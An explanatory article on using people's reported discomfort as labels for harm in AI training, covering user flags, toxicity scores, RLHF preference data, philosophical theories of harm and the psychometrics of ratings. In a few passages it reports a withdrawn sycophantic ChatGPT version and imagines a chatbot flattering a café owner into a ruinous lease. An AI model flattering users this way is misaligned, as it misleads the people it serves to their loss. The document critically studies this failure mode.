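# Self-Reported Discomfort as Ground Truth for Harm in Training AI Systems

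## What does it mean to label harm by reported discomfort?

Labelling harm by reported discomfort means training an AI system to recognise harm by treating people's reports that something hurt, offended or distressed them as the correct answers. A social network does this when it trains a filter on its users' complaints. A medical team does it when it trains a camera system to recognise pain and uses each patient's own rating, such as 6 out of 10, as the correct value. Developers use these reports because no instrument measures harm directly, and because the person affected often knows something that an onlooker does not.

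Most of these systems learn from examples. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, and the model learns to predict it. An annotator is a person who supplies labels, often a worker paid to read and label comments, sometimes an ordinary user pressing a button. Ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model, whether or not those labels are accurate.

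A harm classifier is a model that estimates whether a text, image or conversation is harmful. A reward model also learns from human judgments, but developers use its scores to train another model, typically a chatbot. Bad training labels may cause a classifier to hide the wrong comment, but in a reward model they can change how the chatbot talks to everyone who uses it.

A self-report is what a person says or marks on a scale about their own experience. Developers who label harm by reported discomfort use it as a proxy, measuring it in place of harm itself, though some theories of harm also count discomfort as a harm. Reliability is the share of variation in a measurement that is not random error, and validity is the degree to which the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A panel that reports discomfort with the same hundred comments every week gives reliable labels, whether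 or not those comments harm anyone.

### From an event to a decision

Suppose Dana comments on a newspaper's website in favour of a new cycle lane, and a stranger replies, "You are an idiot. Sell the bike." The reply is the event. An experience, a report, a label and a prediction come between it and a computer's decision to hide it.

Dana reads the reply and it stings. How much it stings depends on more than the words, because from her brother they would have been a joke. If she has had a dozen such replies this month, part of what she feels comes from the other eleven. If she never opens the page again, her neighbours can still read the reply, but she feels nothing from it.

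Dana can now report it or close the tab. If she closes the tab, the website records nothing and can't distinguish her from a reader who did not mind. If she reports it, the report leaves out most of what she felt. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) describes the simplest kind of report button, the one on the short-video service Vine, as "a technical rendition of 'I object'". Users could click it, but they couldn't give a reason, show how strongly they objected or take the report back. Other sites offered menus of reasons written by the platform, but none included an option for material that is troubling and still worth keeping. A report may also not reflect discomfort at all, because people flag things for reasons other than offence. Dana might report a political opponent's comment to get it removed.

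The newspaper then has to turn Dana's click into a label, and it could simply accept her report. *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection* (Yan, 2023), a survey of industry practice, describes how LinkedIn uses members' reports of harassment in messages as ground truth. Blocking the sender also supplies a label, though a less clear one. Many platforms review flags first. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) describes how automated tools and human reviewers examine the flagged item and decide on any sanction. A review can remove spiteful flags, but the label then reflects the reviewer's opinion and the platform's rules as well as Dana's complaint.

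The newspaper could instead send the reply to paid annotators. Dana could have given a first-person rating of how the reply affected her, but the annotators, who have never met her, give a third-person rating of how it would affect others. The Google subsidiary Jigsaw generally showed each comment in one public dataset to between 3 and 10 raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. If seven of ten annotators call the reply to Dana toxic, the newspaper can record 0.7, a soft label that preserves the split, or it can record the majority's "toxic" and lose the three who disagreed. Neither label records how Dana felt, since only the annotators were asked.

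A classifier trained on many thousands of such examples gives each new comment a score. VentureBeat describes the score as a probability, so a comment that 70% of raters called toxic could get a score of 0.7, meaning a 70% chance that a reader will think the same. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API, the best-known classifier of this kind, correspond neither to a comment's severity nor to agreement among annotators. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a mix unlike any real comment section. The service also scores the text without considering the sender, target or earlier conversation, so a brother's joke and a stranger's insult get the same score if the words match.

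The last step is the decision, which needs a threshold. The newspaper might hide everything above 0.7, a cut-off that Hartmann and colleagues cite as typical of the ad hoc choices researchers make with Perspective scores, often without reporting them. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many harmless comments to hide in order to catch a nasty one, and reports of hurt feelings can't settle that, however many there are. What happens to comments above the threshold also varies. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators review comments, or letting readers filter what they see. AI developers have used the same scores to remove text from language models' training data. The stranger's comment, with its score of 0.72, might prompt a warning on one site and be removed from a training corpus somewhere else.

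### Where reports serve as labels

Some of these labels record how somebody felt. Others record a guess about how somebody else would feel, or a judgment not explicitly based on feeling. People often speak of all of them as if they were reports of somebody's own feelings.

Pain research relies most directly on the person's own report. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021) starts from the premise that nobody can measure the experience of pain directly. Clinicians ask patients for a number from 0 to 10 or a mark on a line, and the field commonly calls such verbal reports its "gold standard". Automated pain recognition tries to infer pain from behaviour, mostly from facial movements such as a lowered brow or tightening around the eyes. Trained observers can already code these movements by hand, but they need around a hundred minutes for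 each minute of footage, which is why researchers want to automate the work. If developers train the machine to match patients' ratings, its labels are strictly self-reports. Labels taken from the observers' codes describe facial movements instead, and pain must still be inferred from them. Infants and some people with dementia cannot give a dependable report, so however much data developers collect, they cannot use ratings from the patients who would gain most from such a machine to train or check it.

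User flags come from people who encountered the material in ordinary life, though not always from people it hurt. The gaming platform Roblox (2026) asks players to report anything "they believe is inappropriate or against our policies", which covers both personal distaste and rule-breaking. Its reporting tool also captures some of the scene around the reported object, giving the reviewer context that a flag alone would lack. Crawford and Gillespie describe a case that shows how flags without context can mislead. Several Facebook users flagged a still of two men kissing in the British soap opera *EastEnders* as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised after a public row. If a classifier had been trained on those flags before the apology, its ground truth would have labelled the kiss as pornography.

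Chatbot users can report a bad response with a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in one stage of training, a model writes responses, the company rates them by a set of reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. For an April 2025 version of ChatGPT's model, which it soon withdrew, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals, reasoning that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is reasonable, but a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the response contained an insult, a factual error, or a correct answer that the user did not want.

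In comment scoring, the label is further removed from anyone's own feelings. Perspective API defines a toxic comment as one that is disrespectful, rude or unreasonable and is also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The second condition is a prediction about what other people will do. Raters could sometimes skip that prediction because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the instructions to annotators required only one of the two conditions. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that launched the service, also uses the looser wording, describing comments that people called toxic "or likely to make someone leave a conversation". A crude remark that is unlikely to drive anyone away can therefore be labelled toxic without meeting the published definition. The service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and is now in its last weeks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement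 and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the final day, citing advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. The scores will remain in the datasets and models that other people built with them.

Public collections of the same type are still available. *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, for example, contains more than 100,000 discussion comments from English Wikipedia. Several crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) judged whether each comment was toxic or healthy.

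Crowdworkers also made the judgments that shaped early chatbots, but they answered a different question. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked workers to provoke a model into bad behaviour and, at each turn, pick the more harmful of two possible replies. The researchers did not define harm and let workers use their own intuitions. Workers could mark how strongly they preferred one reply, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so a choice between a rude joke and bomb-making advice counted no more than a choice between two rude jokes.

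From these comparisons they trained a reward model, which gives each reply a score. If two scores differ by $\Delta$, the predicted chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Equal scores predict an even split, and a difference of 1 predicts about 73%. The researchers then used the scores as the reward for training the assistant. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so it doesn't measure how harmful either reply is on its own. Even when both replies are vile, one is labeled as preferred. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of this dataset, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) object to treating the preferred reply as harmless when the worker only found it less harmful than the other.

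Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* described an assistant trained "without any human feedback labels for harms", using feedback from an AI system instead. So for some years, harm labels could come from AI systems as well as from human judgments.

### When discomfort and harm part company

Reports can be wrong as labels in two ways. The table compares what a person reports with what happened to them, on the assumption that someone has established what happened by other means.

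| | Harm present | No harm present |
|---|---|---|
| **Discomfort reported** | A sustained campaign of insults | Honest bad news about a business plan |
| **No discomfort reported** | Flattery that leads someone into a ruinous decision | An ordinary recipe request |

Suppose the stranger comes back with friends, and Dana gets forty insults a day for two months. She reports them, stops commenting and sleeps badly. Someone else asks a chatbot for a lentil soup recipe, cooks it and has no complaints. A developer who used reports as ground truth would correctly label the first case harmful and the second harmless without having thought about harm.

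Labels based on discomfort are wrong in the other two cells, bad news and flattery. Suppose a café owner shows a chatbot her plan for a second branch, and it points out that the rent exceeds the takings she can reasonably expect. She is hurt and gives the answer a thumbs-down. If developers treat that rating as a sign of harm, their ground truth contains a false alarm, and a model trained on it learns to treat sound criticism as harmful. If the chatbot praises the plan instead, she gives it a thumbs-up, signs the lease, and loses her savings within a year. Her rating was recorded months before the loss, and no one goes back to correct it.

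If the two answers are compared as replies to the same question, reported discomfort ranks the one that would have saved her money below the one that cost her everything. Asking more people may not help. If ten out of ten café owners dislike the bad news, their agreement makes the label more reliable but no more valid.

False alarms are also easier to find than missed harms. A false alarm produces a complaint, so a reviewer can read the conversation and see that the chatbot was right about the rent. The flattered user was satisfied and didn't complain, so a reviewer who reads only complaints will never see that conversation. A test that uses the same reports as ground truth will also miss the error, because a classifier that passes the flattery as harmless will match the label and be counted as correct.

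## Is discomfort itself a harm?

In the four-cell table, the café owner's thumbs-down is a false alarm because the chatbot was right about the rent. This classification assumes that hurt feelings are not themselves a harm. If they are, her rating was accurate, though it left out the good the answer did her. A sincere report of discomfort can be wrong about harm only if harm is something other than the discomfort itself.

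On one common account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. *Harm as negative prudential value* notes that many philosophers find this the most promising definition, although it faces serious difficulties. The definition also needs a theory of welfare to explain what "worse off" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the standard theories into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories.

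### If only feelings count

Hedonists believe that a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. On this view, discomfort is bad in itself, so when someone sincerely reports that an insult stung, their report is direct evidence of harm.

However, a report covers only a moment of the whole life over which the balance is measured. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a hedonist, measured pleasures and pains by their intensity and duration. If the bad news about the rent hurts the café owner at an intensity of 4 for two days, and losing her savings would hurt at 3 for 300 days, the totals are 8 and 900 units of suffering. Her thumbs-down correctly records the 8 units, but no rating records the 900 she was spared. A hedonist would therefore call the honest answer a small harm that prevented a much larger one. The flattering answer was pleasant on the day but caused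 harm later, once the money ran out.

Hedonists must also count discomfort that other people might prefer to ignore. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that a classical utilitarian has to accept that private conduct harms a religious person who takes offense at it. The same applies to any Facebook user who was really upset by the *EastEnders* kiss. A hedonist could still leave the picture up if removing it would cause more unhappiness than it prevented, but would have to weigh the upset in that decision.

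Harms that nobody feels are a bigger problem. Suppose Dana's friends mock her every day in a private chat, but she never finds out and they are as kind to her as ever. A hedonist has to say that the mockery did her no harm. Robert Nozick made the same point with his "experience machine", which would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your ever knowing that they weren't real. He thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake, which suggests that people care about more than how life feels from the inside.

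Hedonists reply that this reaction is a useful habit of thought, since people who care about real novels and real friends usually end up happier than people who chase pleasure directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the argument unsettled and warns against dismissing hedonism because of the experience machine alone. The dispute matters less for labelling than it seems to, because the café owner's losses will eventually make her unhappy. Even a convinced hedonist therefore needs better evidence than the rating the owner gave on the day.

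### Harms that nobody feels

Desire theorists say that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The café owner wants a second branch that makes money, and the pleasant belief that she'll have one doesn't satisfy that desire. She presumably also wanted a truthful answer to her question. If so, the flattery harmed her as soon as she read it, even though it pleased her.

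People sometimes want things that are bad for them, so desire theorists have refined their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan brought up in a monastery who is offered a job outside as a cook or a gardener. He can't picture either life, so he chooses to stay, though he might have been happier as a gardener. One version of the theory counts only what someone would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Labels based on informed desire would be hard to collect, because nobody can report what they would have wanted if they had known more.

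Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, someone whose memory fades so gently that they never miss it has lost something valuable, even if they report perfect contentment. Critics call such lists elitist, since a philosopher seems to be telling other people what is good for them. Some theorists partly concede the objection by counting an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it, but that brings back the problem of people who have stopped wanting what they lack.

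The economist Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) describes a health survey of widows and widowers in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of the widowers but only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthier, because women in their position had learned to expect little and complain less. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning that people adjust their wants to what they can get. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about it until a government programme told them they were entitled to better.

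A model trained on the Singur answers would learn to predict that widows rarely fall ill. A more careful questionnaire would not correct this if the women sincerely believed what they said.

One objection is that overruling people about their own lives is paternalistic. A researcher who decides that a contented woman is really deprived may be wrong, and may simply prefer a different sort of life. An example from Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, helps separate the cases. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he imagines a Mr. Roe who asks his doctor for a dangerous drug. If Roe believes the drug is safe, he is mistaken about a fact, and stopping him doesn't override any choice he meant to make. If he knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, the state can hardly declare his philosophy of life unsound. The café owner who trusts the flattery resembles the first Roe,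 while a user who knows that a chatbot flatters and likes it that way resembles the second. Sen's widows fit neither description neatly, because their sense of what was worth complaining about had changed.

Calling something a harm also doesn't commit anyone to preventing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold a very elitist theory of welfare and still oppose all interference with other people's choices. This point applies less to a harm classifier, because developers often build one to hide or block whatever it labels harmful.

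### Feinberg's test for offense

Feinberg wanted to know what the criminal law may forbid, so he needed a narrower idea of harm. In *Harm to Others* (1984) he defined it as a setback to someone's interests that results from another person's wrongful act or omission. Interests are things in which a person has a stake, such as their health or their savings. Feinberg accepted that earthquakes and plagues do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but he reserved the legal sense for what people do. A storm that wrecks the café is not a harm in that sense, because it sets back the owner's interests without wronging her. The forty insults a day that kept Dana awake meet both conditions, while the honest answer about the rent meets neither. The flattery set back the owner's interests, but a chatbot is not a person, so someone would have to show that its developers were negligent or otherwise at fault.

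The definition depends on knowing what a person's interests are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* reports the objection that this explains one unclear idea with another, because hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists disagree about what those interests are. Joseph Raz, another philosopher of law, proposed instead that to harm people is to reduce their prospects. His proposal doesn't easily explain why hurting someone is harmful if their options stay the same.

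Feinberg treats offense as separate from harm and less serious. The passage quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) lists disgust, embarrassment, irritation and even boredom among experiences that are unpleasant but not necessarily harmful. He compared them to a neighbour's noise, which seizes your attention and stops you getting on with your day. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) quotes the philosopher Douglas Husak on the main difference, which is that people can be harmed without knowing it but can't be offended without feeling offended. Self-reports are therefore much better suited to labelling offense than harm.

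Even a sincere report of offense doesn't settle what to do about it. *Offense to Others* (1985) weighs the seriousness of the offense against the reasonableness of the conduct. This weighing would apply, for example, if someone posted a photograph of a dead cyclist under a newspaper's article about a cycle lane.

To judge how serious the offense is, Feinberg would ask how strongly readers react, how long the reaction lasts, how many people would share it, and whether they could easily have avoided the picture. They could avoid it if it sits behind a warning, but not if it fills the screen when the page opens. Readers who click through the warning have consented to see the picture, so their offense counts for little. Feinberg also discounts abnormal susceptibility, so the distress of a reader who faints at the sight of a bandage counts for little too.

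In *Offense to Others*, a review of the book, Brubaker says the other side of the balance concerns the person who posted the picture. It includes how much posting it matters to them, whether posting it has any value to society, whether they could have made the same point less offensively, whether people expect such things where it was posted, and whether they acted out of spite. A campaigner who puts the photograph behind a warning, to show that the junction is dangerous, has a good case, but someone who sends it to the cyclist's parents has none. Readers' reports could help with the first side of the balance, but they provide almost no information about the second.

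Feinberg deliberately did not ask whether people have good reason to be offended. In *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (2002), Simester and von Hirsch argue that this was a mistake. A stranger whose bright orange tie irritates you has done you no wrong, even if a thousand other people feel the same. They fear that Feinberg's test could justify a ban on begging if enough people found beggars sufficiently irritating. Feinberg's safeguards make that less likely but don't rule it out. The same problem would arise for a social network that used flags to identify harm in a country where nearly everyone objected to two men kissing. Simester and von Hirsch would first ask what wrong the kiss had done to anyone, which the number of flags doesn't show.

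Discounting unusual reactions creates the opposite danger. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, an earlier version of his view, Feinberg required that almost anyone picked at random from the nation would take offense, whatever their race or sex. Taken literally, that would exclude a slur that hurts only the small minority it names. *Offensive Conduct*, a 1990 dissertation, criticises the law's "standard person" on similar grounds and argues that courts should routinely consider the interests of vulnerable groups. A developer who discards unusual ratings as noise also risks excluding harms that fall only on a minority.

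### An attack on someone's standing

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, defends laws against hate speech because they protect dignity, by which he means a person's basic standing as an ordinary member of society. He agrees that offense is a bad reason for such laws. In *Hate Speech and Free Speech, Part Two*, Waldron (2012) recalls restaurant signs in Miami that said Jews and dogs were not welcome. A Jewish resident might have been furious at such a sign, weary of it, or never have walked down that street. For Waldron, the harm was the same in each case because the sign told everyone that Jews did not belong.

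In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Waldron says such signs take away people's assurance that they can count on just treatment as they go about their lives. He is mainly concerned with written speech, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The insults Dana received would not count as this harm, however much they hurt, because nobody questions a cyclist's place in society. They would if the strangers began writing that people of her religion should leave the country.

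Simpson (2013) argues in *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech* that Waldron has not shown that hate speech does this damage. Simpson accepts that it can harm people directly, as when someone torments a colleague with homophobic abuse for months. But an argument against hate speech in general has to show that it works like pollution, with each small act adding to a climate that eventually harms people. Hate speech could instead be a symptom of existing inequality, and Simpson finds no good reason in Waldron's account to think that it creates or sustains that inequality.

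This is a strong objection to labelling every hateful comment as a harm to its targets' standing. It has less force against the Miami signs, because a restaurant that puts one up presumably also turns people away. Resolving the disagreement would take evidence about how a group's treatment changes as hateful speech spreads or declines, which readers' reports of how they felt would not provide.

### When the word "harm" widens

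Ordinary speakers don't consult any of these theories, and their use of words for harm has changed. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam traced the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice through the psychology literature. He argued that each had expanded to cover new kinds of cases, as when researchers extended "bullying" from the playground to the office, and milder cases of the old kind.

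If Haslam is right, two annotators can feel the same about a comment and label it differently because one uses "harmful" more broadly. Regulating offense might also increase discomfort. Simpson (2018) conjectures that it teaches people to dwell on things they would otherwise have found unpleasant and forgotten.

Wider use isn't always a mistake, though. English courts did not recognise rape within marriage as a crime until 1991, and the legal definition was rightly widened because it had excluded real victims. Haslam's evidence shows that the meanings of the words have widened. Judging whether a particular change was an improvement again requires a theory of harm, because it depends on whether the newly included cases do people the kind of damage the word was meant to identify.

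### What the correct label would be

The theories of welfare agree about the recipe and, at least once Dana is losing sleep, about the two months of insults, but they disagree about the other two cases. Waldron's idea covers only one kind of harm, so his row has blanks where the other rows are filled in.

| Position | What a harm label should record | Honest bad news | Flattery, before the money is lost |
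|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Suffering, added up over time | A small harm that prevents a larger one | No harm yet |
| Desire theories | Whether people get what they want | Helpful overall, though she wanted to avoid the hurt | Harmful if she wanted the truth |
| Objective-list theories | Loss of goods such as knowledge | Helpful, because she learns something true | Harmful, because it misleads her |
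| Feinberg | Wrongful setbacks to interests, with offense labelled separately | Not a harm, and not an offense worth preventing | A risk of harm, if someone is at fault |
| Waldron | Public attacks on a group's equal standing | — | — |

A hedonist could use reported discomfort as the label for how someone feels at that moment, if the report is sincere. Feinberg could use it as part of a label for offense. For everyone else in the table, it is a clue to harm, and its usefulness depends on how often people who report discomfort have also lost something that matters.

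## How is the quality of a subjective rating tested?

When a newspaper asks readers to rate how much a comment upset them, the ratings alone don't show whether they are meaningful. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, offers ways to check. Some checks estimate how much random error the ratings contain. Others look for evidence that the ratings measure discomfort rather than something else, and that a 7 from one reader means the same as a 7 from another.

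### Random error

Suppose a reader rates the stranger's reply to Dana from 0 (no discomfort) to 10, and gives it a 6. On another day she might have said 5 or 7, because she was tired or had just read something worse. Classical test theory writes her rating as

$$X = T + E$$

where $X$ is the rating, $T$ is her "true score" and $E$ is random error. The true score is the average she would give if she could rate the reply again and again with no memory of her earlier answers. The name is misleading, because a true score can be quite wrong. If she misreads the insult as a joke between friends, and would misread it every time, her true score is 0.

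The model assumes that errors average out to zero and are unrelated to true scores. The variance of the ratings is then $\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(E)$, and reliability is the part that comes from $T$:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(X)}$$

If the ratings of a hundred comments have a variance of 4, with 1.2 of it due to differences in true scores and the other 2.8 due to noise, the reliability is 1.2 divided by 4, or 0.3.

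Nobody can observe $T$, so researchers estimate reliability from repeated ratings. In a test-retest study, people rate the same things twice. The two sets of ratings share $T$ but have separate errors, so the correlation between them equals the reliability. This works only if people's feelings stay the same, because a real change lowers the correlation, and if they have forgotten their first answers, because remembering them raises it.

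Correlation also ignores constant differences. If one annotator gives three comments 2, 5 and 8 and another gives them 4, 7 and 10, the ratings correlate perfectly even though the annotators never agree. An intraclass correlation can count that gap as error. Its absolute-agreement form divides the variance between comments by the total variance, including the variance between annotators. In this example, the variance is 9 between comments, 2 between annotators and 0 from random error, so the result is 9/11, or 0.82. The consistency form leaves out the variance between annotators and gives 1. A website that only ranks comments can use the consistency form, but one that hides every comment above a fixed score needs the absolute-agreement form.

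For labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic", researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also copes with missing answers and any number of annotators:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators read 100 comments. They agree that 5 are toxic and 85 are not, and each labels 5 others toxic that the other annotator does not. They agree on 90% of the comments, but toxic labels are so rare that random assignment would produce disagreement on only about 18%, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.45.

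### What averaging can fix

The usual remedy for noisy ratings is to collect more of them. If $k$ annotators rate each comment with independent errors, averaging their ratings leaves $\text{var}(T)$ alone and divides $\text{var}(E)$ by $k$. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, where $\rho$ is the reliability of a single rating:

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.3 and ten raters, this is 3/3.7, or 0.81. The early raters help most.

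| Raters per comment | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation a perfect predictor can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column is the square root of the reliability. Noise in the labels limits how well any classifier can appear to perform, an effect called attenuation. A classifier that predicted every true score exactly would still correlate at only 0.70 with labels whose reliability is 0.49, because it can't predict the random errors. One that correlates at 0.65 with those labels has a correlation of 0.65/0.70, or about 0.93, with the true scores. The limit holds only if the classifier's predictions are unrelated to the errors in the test labels. A model that has memorised those labels, errors included, can exceed the limit.

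Averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share. Suppose a comment contains a slur that none of the ten annotators has seen before, and all of them rate the comment 0. Adding a hundred more annotators from the same town would probably not change the average. The reliability formula doesn't reveal these errors, because it treats a mistake that everyone makes every time as part of the true score.

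### Evidence of validity

Validity is harder to test because nobody has a set of correct discomfort values to compare with the ratings. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) describe the task as justifying a link between the numbers a procedure produces and the amounts of the thing it is supposed to measure. Their example is the thermometer, for which scientists built up that justification gradually by checking theory and experiment against each other.

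One kind of evidence is about content, meaning whether the questions cover the whole concept. A questionnaire on verbal abuse that asks about insults but not threats fails this test, however consistently people answer it. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) warn in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* that very concrete questions about big concepts are often more reliable without being more valid. For example, a count of swear words would be almost perfectly reliable but a poor guide to who was hurt.

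Researchers can also interview people about how they arrived at an answer. King and colleagues did this with a health question about someone who can run 20 km. Some respondents in sub-Saharan Africa thought that only an odd or even mentally ill person would want to run that far, so they judged the runner less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

Correlations can also provide evidence of a rating's quality. A discomfort rating should correlate with other measures of discomfort (convergent evidence) and much less with unrelated things such as typing speed (discriminant evidence). It should also predict outcomes that discomfort plausibly causes, such as leaving the website. But correlations can mislead, as Pedersen and colleagues show with a simple example. If you stack identical blocks, the weight of each stack rises exactly in line with its height, yet a balance and a ruler measure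 different things. Ratings of offense and ratings of harm could correlate just as closely in a dataset where nearly every harmful comment is also rude, but the correlation would weaken if someone added comments that are harmful but polite, such as flattery.

### Does a 7 mean the same to everyone?

Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying discomfort, $D$, have the same chance of giving each answer $X$, whatever group $G$ they belong to:

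$$P(X \mid D, G) = P(X \mid D)$$

Ratings from different groups can be partly comparable or not comparable at all. Suppose people in one town add 2 to every rating but otherwise use the scale like everyone else. Their ratings overstate how upset they are compared with people in the next town, but a rise from 4 to 6 still means the same in both places. If they also spread their answers more widely, the rises aren't comparable either.

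Ranking places by self-reported illness can put them almost exactly in reverse order of health. King and colleagues quote Sen, who also noted that widows in Singur rarely called themselves ill, on a similar pattern across Indian states. Kerala had the highest life expectancy in India and also the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, where medical facilities were poor and life expectancy was low, had one of the lowest. People in the United States reported more illness than people in either state.

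King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes as a correction. Respondents rate themselves and then rate several fictional people, described in a sentence or two, on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings should reflect how people use the scale. For example, Dana and her neighbour could rate their own discomfort and that of two fictional readers. Ali received a single rude reply, and Beth received rude replies for a week.

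| | Self | Ali | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Neighbour | 7 | 6 | 9 |

The neighbour gives herself a higher number than Dana does. But Dana places herself above Beth, while the neighbour places herself between Ali and Beth, so Dana is probably more distressed. In King and colleagues' simplest method, the analyst discards the original number and keeps only the person's place among the vignettes.

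One study asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to deal with issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, whose voters had recently removed a ruling party in a free election. Correcting the answers for how respondents rated fictional people on the same scale reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of a fictional man who lacks clean water, can't vote and "suffers in silence".

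That result agrees with what most people would expect, but such agreement is not quite a test. A better test compared self-reported eyesight with measured eyesight. Surveys in China and Slovakia asked people how much difficulty they had recognising someone across the road, and many respondents also took an eye-chart test. Measured vision was clearly worse in China. A standard analysis of the self-reports found no difference between the countries, but the vignette-corrected analysis also found worse vision in China.

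The method assumes that people use the scale for themselves as they do for the fictional characters, and that they all understand each character's situation in the same way. Both assumptions could fail with discomfort. Someone who thinks she ought to be tougher than other people may rate Beth's week of insults at 8 but an identical week of her own at 4. Readers may also fill in details about Beth from their own lives, an objection that Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) take seriously in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*.

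They therefore added questions without characters, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. They recruited 3,358 respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. After allowing for random error, they could describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers, a "shifter" that moves all the answers up or down and a "stretcher" that spreads them out or squeezes them together. About three-fifths of the variation in scale use carried over from one kind of question to another. The rest was specific to the topic, so using the circle questions to correct Dana's ratings would remove only part of the problem.

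The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with people's age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Allowing for both scale use and random error cut the apparent spread of well-being between people by more than half. To test the correction, Benjamin and colleagues had people rate their height from 0 to 100 and then give it in ordinary units. The two matched better after the correction.

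Their follow-up survey, a median of seven weeks later, also shows why a good test-retest result can be misleading. About half of the variation in people's shifters and nearly 90% of the variation in their stretchers persisted. Someone who habitually gives high numbers will do so again in the follow-up, which raises the test-retest correlation across people without helping researchers identify who is more upset.

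Two numbers per person can't describe every rating habit, either. Some people round their answers to a few prominent values, such as 0, 5 or 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education predicts who rounds their life satisfaction ratings, and that this rounding helps explain why, after adjusting for income, education had appeared to do little for happiness or even reduce it.

### Can feelings be ranked?

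Even if everyone uses a scale identically, its steps may not be equal. The answers show the order of the categories but not the distances between them. Suppose ten readers rate two comments as "not at all", "somewhat" or "very" upsetting. All ten find comment A somewhat upsetting. Six find comment B not at all upsetting, and four find it very upsetting. If the newspaper codes the answers as 0, 1 and 2, A averages 1.0 and B averages 0.8, so A appears worse. But if "very" is five times as bad as "somewhat", the codes should be 0, 1 and 5. A still averages 1.0, but B averages 2.0, so B is worse.

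Economists have worried about this problem for decades. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, they had effectively given up comparing people's feelings until interest returned in the 1970s. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that the problem undermines nearly every claim that one group is happier on average than another. Real data will probably never meet the strict conditions for ranking two groups without further assumptions. On a scale with three answers, for example, nobody in the happier group could choose the lowest answer and nobody in the other group could choose the highest.

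Researchers usually add an assumption, such as that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. Bond and Lang show that this isn't enough. Suppose a group's happiness, $H$, has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Replacing every $H$ with $e^{cH}$, where $c$ is a positive number, keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the happy end of the scale. The group's new mean is

$$e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

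which rises with the variance as well as with the old mean. Say group A has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.0, and group B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.4. At $c = 1$ the groups tie, and at any higher value B is ahead. If the less happy group varies less, stretching the unhappy end of the scale reverses the order instead. Only groups with exactly equal variances are safe.

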